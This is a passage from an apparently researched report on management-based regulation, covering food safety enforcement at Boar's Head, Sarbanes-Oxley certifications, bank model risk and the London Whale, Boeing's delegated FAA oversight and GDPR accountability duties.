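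The company had no legally required plan that could have failed. It committed fraud, and enforcement was too weak to catch it because Georgia's inspectors, who visited on FDA's behalf, did not see the test results. In 2015 a court sentenced the company's president, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison. A numerical limit would not have stopped him, because his company controlled the test results.

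President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act in 2011, and FDA wrote the main rule for food factories in 2015. The rule requires a written hazard analysis and "preventive controls", which cover more than HACCP's critical control points. A factory must consider bacteria, allergens, chemicals and ingredients adulterated for profit. Some controls have numerical limits, but others, such as cleaning a production line between a peanut product and a peanut-free one, may not need them. If a factory relies on a supplier to control a hazard, it must check that supplier, so FDA's law covers raw materials, which were the reason USDA could not act against Supreme Beef.

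FDA visits far less often than USDA, whose inspectors are in meat plants every working day. Even under FDA's earlier HACCP rule for seafood, inspectors came only about once a year. In about half of those visits, the product line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. The 2011 law set a target of 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but FDA made 1,024 in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (2026). FDA officials call the target unrealistic. A spokeswoman told CBS News (*Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years*, 2026) that the agency sends inspectors where the risk is greatest.

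### Boar's Head

In 2024 liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people with *Listeria monocytogenes*, and ten died. Listeria grows in the refrigerator, and people eat deli meat without cooking it again. Cooking at the plant kills the bacteria, but they can get onto the meat between cooking and packaging, even when the oven log shows that every batch was cooked correctly.

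USDA lets plants choose among three approaches to that danger. They can treat the product after cooking and add something that suppresses growth, do one of the two, or rely on sanitation alone. Jarratt relied on sanitation alone, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). USDA also sets a strict numerical limit of no detectable Listeria in ready-to-eat meat. FSIS tested Jarratt's products every month, its highest routine frequency for any plant, and missed the problem. That is unsurprising, because if one package in 100 were contaminated, twelve random samples would all miss it about 89 percent of the time.

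The inspectors were Virginia state employees working under a federal agreement. In the six months before the investigation, they recorded meat residue on equipment, black mould, insects and blood on a floor. Beach (2026), in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, traces such problems back to at least 2019.

The official statistics made this look tolerable. FSIS counted 35 violations in 1,048 inspection tasks, or nearly 97 percent compliance. A separate violation rate for the rules most relevant to public health was 1.47 percent that spring, below the early-warning threshold of 2.49 percent. Both rates measure how often inspectors find a violation, and are of little use for telling whether they keep finding the same one.

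The plan, its execution and its enforcement all failed at Jarratt. The plan was legal but weak. A 2022 assessment had found that it did not list every surface on which Listeria could reach the food. Workers also carried it out badly, leaving residue on equipment that the company's own checks had cleared. Enforcement seems the clearest failure, because officials already had the evidence. Officials told ABC News that the company took "corrective actions in keeping with FSIS regulations" (*Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules*). Each time the company cleaned a surface, one record was closed, but nobody dealt with the pattern of repeated violations. The Government Accountability Office had warned in 2002 that inspectors were not consistently identifying repeat violations, partly because USDA had no uniform criteria for them. In 2025 FSIS promised training to help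 inspectors recognise systemic problems.

Boar's Head disputes how much the dirt mattered. Its food safety chief, Natalie Dyenson, blamed specific problems with liverwurst equipment and said dried residue had already been through a step that kills germs, according to The Independent's *Boar's Head plant reopens after listeria outbreak that killed 10 people*. Her view has some support, because inspectors found similar conditions at three other Boar's Head plants (Fortune, 2025), but investigators tied this outbreak only to Jarratt. However, residue can feed Listeria that arrives after cooking, which is why FSIS counts poor sanitation as a notable contributing factor.

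The Jarratt plant reopened in February 2026 with federal inspectors and, according to Boar's Head (2026), a stricter approach than sanitation alone. In the second half of 2025, inspectors recorded dozens of violations at the Boar's Head plant in Petersburg, Virginia, including failures to follow the company's own written procedures for Listeria testing. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026), a food-safety lawyer and critic of the company, describes receiving 78 pages of records that did not answer his question.

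FSIS had planned for an expert committee to recommend changes to its Listeria rule by 2026, but USDA dissolved the committee in 2025. Truthdig reports that FSIS also lost about 9 percent of its staff in the first half of that year.

One reform is going ahead in January 2027, when FSIS will start phasing in a requirement for inspectors to swab four surfaces whenever they sample a ready-to-eat product, according to *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026). FSIS has not published the results of its pilot. At a plant that FSIS samples monthly, inspectors would take 48 swabs a year. During the outbreak investigation at Jarratt, FSIS took 60 surface swabs and 21 other samples in two days, and only one came back positive, from a pallet jack that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. The new swabs may give earlier warning than that result suggests, because laboratories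 will also look for harmless species of Listeria, which thrive in the same places as the harmful kind.

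## Challenge inside the firm and the power to reject: bank models, internal controls and resolution plans

Inspectors can swab a meat slicer for Listeria, but they have no comparable test for a bank's loans and trades. Officials mostly learn how large a bank's future losses might be from the bank's own calculations. American law therefore depends heavily on people inside the bank checking one another's work and on executives signing off on the results. Regulators can also publicly reject one document, a large bank's plan for how it would be wound up if it failed.

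### Signing for the controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act covers publicly traded companies in every industry, and its purpose is accurate accounts rather than safe operations. It is still management-based regulation, because each company designs its own precautions, called internal controls, and must assess whether they work.

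Suppose a manufacturer worries that its sales staff might record sales that never happened. It requires a clerk outside the sales department to match every invoice to a delivery note before the sale enters the accounts. Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess such controls each year and publish their conclusion. They might check 40 invoices and find that the clerk skipped the match on three. They must then decide whether this is a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error large enough to matter to investors. If it is, they cannot call the controls effective. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor of a larger company must also test the controls and give its own opinion.

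Section 302 makes two people answer for the result. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, it is not misleading, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Another section makes a knowingly false certification a crime, with up to 20 years in prison if it is wilful. (New York later borrowed the annual signature for financial firms' cybersecurity programmes.)

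Having to certify accounts personally can make executives hesitate to approve false ones. Weston Smith, a finance chief at the hospital company HealthSouth, testified that he had balked at certifying false accounts in August 2002, weeks after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. He signed, but went to prosecutors the following March, and the fraud came out. HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy became the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

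Penalties for bad controls alone are rare and small. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, charged four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten years running without fixing them. None paid more than $200,000. Rice, Weber and Wu, in a 2015 study in *The Accounting Review*, found that among companies that had to correct their accounts, lawsuits and management departures were more likely at those that had already reported weak controls. The earlier report may have helped to show that managers knew. The added risk gives companies a reason not to report weaknesses. Many that do report them don't fix them. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a software vendor's count, classes 76 percent of managers' adverse reports in 2025 as repeats.

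The auditor's test raises compliance costs. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that, in a sample of 96 companies, those subject to the test spent 19 percent more on compliance than exempt ones, and that the burden was heavier for small companies relative to their size. Thomson Reuters reported that one drug company's chief executive told a House hearing the company had spent $11 million complying with section 404(b).

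The benefit of the audits is harder to establish. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reported that exempt companies generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than companies with audited controls. But exempt companies are mostly small or new, and would probably make more mistakes anyway. In a later sample of 100 corrections, GAO found that 73 percent of the exempt companies cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, against 59 percent of the others. The sample included only companies that had already got their accounts wrong, so it can't show how many errors the audits prevented.

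Lawrence Cunningham, a corporate-law scholar, told the same House hearing that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", because a company with strong controls can still misreport. In his written testimony, Cunningham (2025) called for reassessing section 404(b) in particular. The SEC has since proposed requiring the auditor's opinion from fewer companies, according to *SOX 404(b) Changes*, a summary by the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter. Managers would still have to make and sign their own assessment.

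### Effective challenge

A bank's accounts can be accurate while the model that measures its risks is wrong. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 to address this problem. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, recording what each was for and where it was unreliable. They also asked banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers and users, who would check whether its theory and data made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes.

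The guidance called the underlying principle "effective challenge" and made it depend on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with trading profits has little incentive to object. One who can't follow the mathematics will miss errors, and one whom the traders can ignore will find errors but be unable to get them corrected.

SR 11-7 was guidance, not a rule, so departing from it was not in itself illegal. Examiners could still criticise a bank that did so, and could act if its modelling was bad enough to count as an "unsafe or unsound" practice, which the law forbids. Insurers and asset managers also used SR 11-7 as a template for their own frameworks, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog.

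### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In the first three months of 2012, they tripled the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. The trades were so large that the press called the unknown trader behind them the "London Whale". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and many recorded calls.

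The office had a $95 million limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss it should exceed on only about five trading days in a hundred. In January it went over the limit for four days, and Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, was notified. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model instead of selling holdings to reduce its risk, and its measured risk fell at once from $132 million to $66 million.

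Bank staff had discussed lowering the limit to $70 million to match the new model's lower measurements, but nobody did so. Because the new model halved the measurements, leaving the limit at $95 million was roughly the same as raising the old limit to $190 million. By 6 April, value at risk was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one.

Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. The model should have calculated the percentage change in certain market rates by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. A rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, for example, should have counted as a 9.5 percent change (0.2 divided by 2.1) but counted as 4.8 percent (0.2 divided by 4.2). JPMorgan's task force concluded that this probably halved the measured volatility. The analyst who had designed the model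 also ran it, typing data into several spreadsheets by hand each day. He told the subcommittee that he had never received enough money to automate it.

JPMorgan did have independent reviewers, the Model Review Group. They noticed the manual process and asked for a plan to fix it, but set no completion date, and the office never did the work. They ran only limited tests against past results, and the subcommittee found no evidence that they had asked why the risk had halved. JPMorgan denied that it changed the model to let the traders take more risk. An OCC expert thought the timing was no coincidence, and Dimon conceded that the change had that effect.

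In another dispute the challenger was clearly competent but lacked influence, which is also one of SR 11-7's conditions. A different measure, which estimated the worst loss in a year of severe market stress, reached $6.3 billion in February. The investment office's chief market risk officer called the results "garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran model risk for the whole bank, replied that the model had not changed and that the traders had added $33 billion of positions. He was right, but the traders had already made their disastrous March purchases by the time he persuaded the head of the office.

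The office breached its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. One breach did stop trading, but the portfolio was already enormous by then. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a Yale case study, reports that the head of the office ordered the halt on 23 March after learning that the portfolio had exceeded another limit the day before.

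The OCC received many of the reports as the breaches happened, along with emails about the new model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the OCC had analysed the breaches or asked about the trades behind them. This weakens the lesson from Texas City that the regulator should have the company's list of known problems, because the OCC had such a list and apparently didn't read it. JPMorgan had withheld information, including the portfolio's growth during 2011, so the OCC would have had to work out from the breaches how serious the position was.

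That spring, as the bank prepared its first-quarter report, some executives had reservations about signing the internal certifications that supported the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications by Dimon and the finance chief, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013). Their reservations were a useful warning that stayed inside the company. Senior managers knew of serious control failures in the investment office but did not properly inform the audit committee. On 10 May the bank filed the report anyway and declared its disclosure controls effective, according to the SEC's order. In July it corrected the quarter's results by adding $660 million of trading losses.

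JPMorgan paid about $920 million to four American and British regulators in September 2013, and another $100 million to a fifth the next month. The trading loss was about six times these payments combined. American authorities charged two former traders with fraud but dropped the cases in 2017, and charged no senior executive over the certifications.

### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance still recommends validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities. But OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which removes most of the pressure of the old guidance. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They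 also withdrew the OCC's handbook for examining model risk, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

Supporters of the change can fairly say that good practice differs between banks and that SR 11-7 did not stop the London Whale. But after the loss, the OCC found JPMorgan's management of these models unsafe and unsound. The OCC had the authority to intervene in January 2012 but did not use it until later.

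### What a bank gains from a low estimate

Ordinary German lending provides better evidence on incentives than the London Whale, which was one episode at one bank. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. From 2007, under the international Basel II rules, a German bank could base the amount of capital on its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, once supervisors had approved its models.

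Under the formula's standard assumptions, a bank with €100 million of loans to large companies needs about €9.2 million of capital if it estimates a 2 percent chance of default, and about €7.4 million if it estimates 1 percent. The lower estimate frees about €1.8 million to support more lending.

Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig could compare loans under the two systems during the same period (*The limits of model-based regulation*, 2022). They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it. In a working-paper version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. If a bank had estimated 1 percent, that would mean 50 to 100 percent more defaults than it expected.

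The banks seem to have known which borrowers were riskier, because they charged more for the loans whose risk they understated to the regulator. This makes the understatement hard to explain as an honest mistake. The surprise of the financial crisis probably doesn't explain most of it either, since the crisis hit the loans under both systems.

In a policy brief on the study, Behn and colleagues favour simpler and more transparent rules. Such rules also have a drawback, because if the law demands the same capital for sound and shaky borrowers, a bank has a reason to prefer the shaky ones, who pay more interest. The latest Basel rules compromise by keeping the models but setting a floor. When the floor is fully in force, a bank will not be able to use its models to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation.

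### Plans that regulators rejected

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills". A plan must explain how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without destabilizing the financial system. For example, it must show which subsidiaries would need cash and how payment systems would keep running if the company that operates them for the group failed.

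The Federal Reserve and the FDIC both review a bank's resolution plan. If they jointly find it "not credible", the bank must correct it by a deadline. If it does not, they can impose tougher capital requirements or restrict its growth and activities, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business. A bank can keep operating throughout, whereas a British offshore operator must wait for acceptance before it starts.

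The agencies used the power sparingly at first. In 2014 the FDIC judged 11 banks' plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so no deadline followed. On 13 April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected five banks' plans (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016) and gave the banks until 1 October to fix the faults. The agencies' concerns included cash, shared services and how the banks would decide when to trigger a bankruptcy, according to American Banker.

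| Bank | Finding in April 2016 | Result in December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street | Not credible, by both agencies | Faults corrected |
| Wells Fargo | Not credible, by both agencies | Faults remained; restrictions imposed |
| Goldman Sachs | Not credible, by the FDIC alone | No joint finding to enforce |
| Morgan Stanley | Not credible, by the Federal Reserve alone | No joint finding to enforce |
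| Citigroup | Neither agency rejected it | None needed |

Wells Fargo had not done enough to simplify its corporate structure or secure its shared services. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) announced that the bank could not set up new international banking entities or buy any non-bank company until it fixed these problems. It also faced a cap on the size of some businesses if it missed a further deadline in March 2017. The agencies accepted its corrections in April 2017.

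All five banks revised their plans within about a year, which is good evidence that a public rejection with a deadline and a credible sanction gets a firm to revise its plan. It doesn't show that the plans would work. In 2024 the agencies still found weaknesses in how four of the eight banks planned to wind down their derivatives. They again disagreed about one of the four. The FDIC considered Citigroup's plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not.

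### The bank failures of 2023

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic between March and May 2023 don't show whether the revised plans were better, because none of the three was among the eight banks or had to file a Dodd-Frank plan. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan under a separate FDIC rule only in December 2022. Its depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when the bank closed. The government then protected all depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared that the run would spread.

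Credit Suisse came closer to testing a resolution plan. Swiss officials had spent years preparing for the failure of the bank, one of the most important in the world. In March 2023 they had a resolution plan ready, but arranged an emergency takeover by UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later judged that resolution would have been feasible. But the officials, who had to choose over a weekend, evidently thought using the plan was riskier than the takeover.

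The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded to a breach by changing its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk, much as at JPMorgan ten years earlier. The bank then had no chief risk officer for most of the rest of the year. Supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses, and when it failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

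## Management systems and delegated oversight: aviation safety from airlines to Boeing

The people who challenged JPMorgan's models worked for the bank and answered to it. Boeing also pays people to check its work, but more than 1,000 of them do so as legal representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and supervises their unit. The FAA also requires airlines, and now manufacturers, to run safety management systems, so much of its job is to check how well companies check themselves.

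### One hazard report

An aviation safety management system has four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The FAA's 2024 rule, *Safety Management Systems*, sets out the current requirements and gives the example of a badly calibrated tool on an aircraft production line. The technician using it does not know about the fault, and an airline's pilots later notice small but repeated problems with the aircraft's controls.

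Whether the pilots report the problems depends partly on promotion, which means training and communication. The airline should have taught them that minor oddities are worth reporting, and it must give them a confidential way to report them. That channel belongs to assurance, the part of the system that monitors how safely the company operates. An analyst reads the reports together and sees that several pilots have described the same fault.

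The next step is risk management, in which the airline works out what the fault could lead to and how likely that is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its written policy must say which managers may make that decision. It must also set out the responsibilities of an "accountable executive", who controls the money and staff and therefore cannot blame someone else for a lack of funding.

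The airline can't repair a factory tool, but the rule requires it to notify any company that could deal with the hazard. The manufacturer must investigate. If it traces the fault to the tool, it corrects the calibration, inspects its tools more often and sends maintenance instructions to the operators of the affected aircraft. Its auditors later check whether the tools have stayed calibrated.

Each company must have a process for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the rule sets no common standard like the ALARP test for British offshore operators.

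### From Annex 19 to the 2024 rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published its standard on safety management, Annex 19, in 2013. Annex 19 applies to governments, which then write rules for their own companies. In the United States, Congress had told the FAA in 2010 to require management systems from airlines. The FAA issued that rule in January 2015, and by 2018 every airline had a system the agency found acceptable.

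In April 2024 the FAA extended the duty to charter operators, air-tour companies and the main aircraft and engine manufacturers. NBAA (2024), a trade association for business aviation, counted almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air-tour companies.

| Company | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Submit a plan for introducing the system | 28 November 2024 |
| Airlines | Update the system they already have | 28 May 2025 |
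| Manufacturers | Have the system in operation | 28 May 2027 |
| Charter and air-tour operators | Have the system in operation and declare that it complies | 28 May 2027 |

The FAA must approve a manufacturer's plan, while a charter operator only has to send in its declaration. Both must show evidence to the FAA if it asks.

Most charter operators still had much work to do. In October 2023, 45 of them belonged to the FAA's voluntary programme, about 2 percent of the number the rule now covers, though others may have built a system without joining. Thirty design and manufacturing companies were taking part in a similar programme, and the FAA had accepted the systems of five. AIN (2024), a trade publication, found strong support for the new rule but also concern among safety advisers about how much preparation it would take. Charter operators' declarations are not due until May 2027, so a full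 count of those that have complied will probably not be available before then.

Small operators objected that the FAA had designed the system for large airlines. They had a point, since a pilot who is a company's only employee has nobody to report to in confidence. The FAA dropped the confidential reporting requirement and several others for such companies but kept the rest.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year and did not put a dollar value on its benefits. It counted 248 charter and air-tour accidents between 2015 and 2019, and judged that a management system could have mitigated deaths or serious injuries in 39 of them, or about one in six. That judgment was made in hindsight and assumes that the operators would have used the system well.

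### Employees who act for the regulator

In the 1920s, Congress first allowed aviation officials to delegate some of their work. A 2005 rule made it easier to delegate to whole organisations, and Boeing received its current type of authority in 2009.

Members of Boeing's unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the FAA. They are legally distinct from Boeing while they do this work and must act independently of it, but Boeing still employs them. The work leads to several kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, a production certificate approves the factory's ability to build it repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

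Coglianese and Lazer argue for self-written plans on the grounds that the company knows more than the state, and the argument for delegation is the same. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

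American design rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. But Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the rule did not stop the company from relying on one sensor. A House committee reported in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, but did not tell the agency. Boeing had assumed about four seconds. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots, who were responsible for information about training, had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

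A strict design rule therefore gave little protection once the company had misjudged the hazard. The delegated employees had the technical knowledge that the FAA lacked, but they did not correct the mistake or pass that knowledge on to the FAA.

### Boeing's manuals and its employees

In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected a formal management system to bring it only small safety benefits. In 2015, as part of a $12 million settlement with the FAA, it pledged to introduce one for its commercial aircraft. The FAA accepted the system in 2020, after both crashes and four years before its rule covered manufacturers. The crashes are therefore weak evidence of how a finished system performs, but the five years it took to get there show how slowly a company can carry out a voluntary pledge.

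In December 2020, Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and delegated unit. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its report, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing's procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but many employees did not know what the management system was for or how it worked. The documents changed constantly, and Boeing described one revision of its main manual only as a "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many employees had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned.

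Ignorance of this kind is fairly weak evidence of danger, because a mechanic can do careful work without having heard of "safety assurance". The panel's findings about reporting are more worrying. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. Managers did not consistently enter those reports into the system, so a hazard might never reach the people responsible for assessing it. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from their own part of the company.

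Boeing had moved its delegated unit away from the design engineers in 2021, which the panel thought reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay or by ranking someone higher for furlough, and some engineers in the unit said they still answered to their old supervisors in practice. FAA staff also said their own managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either.

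The panel studied only Boeing and relied mostly on interviews, so its report cannot show whether other manufacturers do better. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A Senate Commerce Committee statement on the report called for "a real SMS [safety management system] with teeth".

### The door plug

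On 18 September 2023, while the panel was still at work, someone at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened a door plug on a new 737 MAX 9 so workers could repair nearby rivets. A door plug fills an exit the airline does not need, and opening this one meant removing four bolts. Workers closed it the next day without putting the bolts back.

Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the parts workers had taken out and the inspections needed afterwards. Nobody created one, so no inspection followed. On 5 January 2024 the door plug came off Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

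The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write rules or issue fines, blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that, for at least ten years, workers had struggled to comply with the instruction on removing parts. Boeing had tried several times to correct this, and the FAA accepted the corrections, but they did not work. The FAA's audit and record systems were poor at revealing repeated faults, the same weakness that let violations accumulate at the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt.

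Assurance should pick up a pattern like a decade of trouble with one instruction and pass it to risk management. But Boeing was still developing its system, and NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) adds that the system had no formal FAA oversight in the two years before the accident. A mature system with proper oversight might have done better. Still, the FAA had already accepted Boeing's system as meeting the intent of its rule, so acceptance was evidently a poor guide to whether the system worked in the factory.

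FAA inspectors had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX since November 2019, when the agency took that task away from Boeing, so delegation of the final certificate cannot explain the accident. The inspectors checked aircraft at the end of production, when the cabin wall already hid the door plug. A check on the day workers closed the plug would have had a much better chance of finding the missing bolts.

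The FAA has since returned the task of issuing certificates to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took alternate weeks issuing them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA (2026) reports that after eight months their findings about production quality were comparable. Boeing has issued the certificates for all new aircraft of both types since 20 July 2026.

The alternating weeks are better evidence than the agency had in August 2023, when officials first tried to return the authority. View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found those officials had no objective criteria and, for the 787, only three inspections to rely on. The comparison suggests that Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the FAA's, but it does not show that either group would notice a fault that workers had covered up and failed to record. The FAA says its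 inspectors will now spend more time on risks earlier in production, which is a sensible response to the Renton accident.

When they announced the findings in June 2025, NTSB officials said that Boeing and the FAA had both improved but needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737*, 2025). In November 2026 the inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method for assessing manufacturers' risks, according to airliners.de's *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (2026).

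### How much airlines owe to their management systems

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. It is hard to credit management systems for this record, because about half the period had passed before the duty to have one fully applied. The FAA began a voluntary pilot project in 2007 and did not have acceptable systems from every airline until 2018.

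Much of the improvement is older still. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The team studied past accidents and incidents and picked specific remedies. The FAA also required one of them, equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The 83 percent figure is the team's own, but it is clear how prescriptive rules of this kind work, and they have a long record.

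Protected reporting also came before safety management systems were required. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected reports of such near misses, removed the names and circulated the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, provided it involved no crime or accident.

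The 2024 rule builds on this tradition by requiring every company with more than one person to let employees report hazards in confidence. The largest manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of the reports every six months. Congress shielded some of the safety information that companies submit under the 2020 law from public-records requests. People are probably more candid as a result, but outsiders are less likely to notice when a company keeps reporting the same fault.

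The other methods rely heavily on accident investigation. Investigators recovered the Alaska Airlines door plug from a Portland neighbourhood and could tell from its condition that the bolts had been missing before the flight. They were also free to criticise the FAA, which had a stake in their findings.

Management systems therefore seem to deserve a modest share of the credit. Their effect is hard to isolate because a good system includes reporting and internal investigation, which many airlines already had. The FAA itself describes the evidence from its volunteers as "anecdotal". One company said its executives heard about new hazards sooner, and another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. These benefits are plausible, especially for hazards that no rule anticipates, but neither company had a comparison group.

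On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 earlier occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data and ran safety management systems in many of its own branches, but it had not moved the helicopter route.

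## Documents kept for inspection: accountability duties in European data protection law

Companies write the documents that European data protection law requires, keep them, and hand them over if an official asks, often after something has gone wrong. The authorities supervising them therefore rarely have anything like the near-miss records the FAA had for Reagan airport before the 2025 collision.

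The EU chose this arrangement deliberately. A 1995 directive generally required organisations to notify an authority before processing personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Legislators came to think that these notifications were expensive and did not always protect people, so they left the duty out of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Britain kept nearly the same text when it left the EU.

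### What a company must be able to show

The GDPR's term for this approach is accountability. Under Article 5(2), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must follow the law's principles, such as collecting no more data than it needs, and be able to demonstrate that it does. A company that follows the principles but can't show it is therefore in breach. Article 24 requires the controller to take measures suited to the risk and update them when necessary.

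Article 30 requires organisations to keep a record of how they process personal data. For a loyalty card, a supermarket would write down why it collects the data, what kinds of data it holds and about whom, who else receives the data, when it will delete them and roughly how it secures them. The authority can demand this record but does not routinely receive it. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees can be exempt only for occasional processing, so a ten-person firm with a payroll still needs a record.

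Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three examples: large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, large-scale monitoring of public places, and automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects. National authorities publish longer lists. In other cases, the company decides for itself whether it needs an assessment. If it concludes that it doesn't, it must record that conclusion, according to Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide.

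The assessment must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. The company does not need official approval for the assessment, and the GDPR contains no general duty to follow it. The company must review whether its practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. If it has dropped a safeguard in the assessment, the authority would normally have to show that this broke some other duty, such as the duty to keep data secure.

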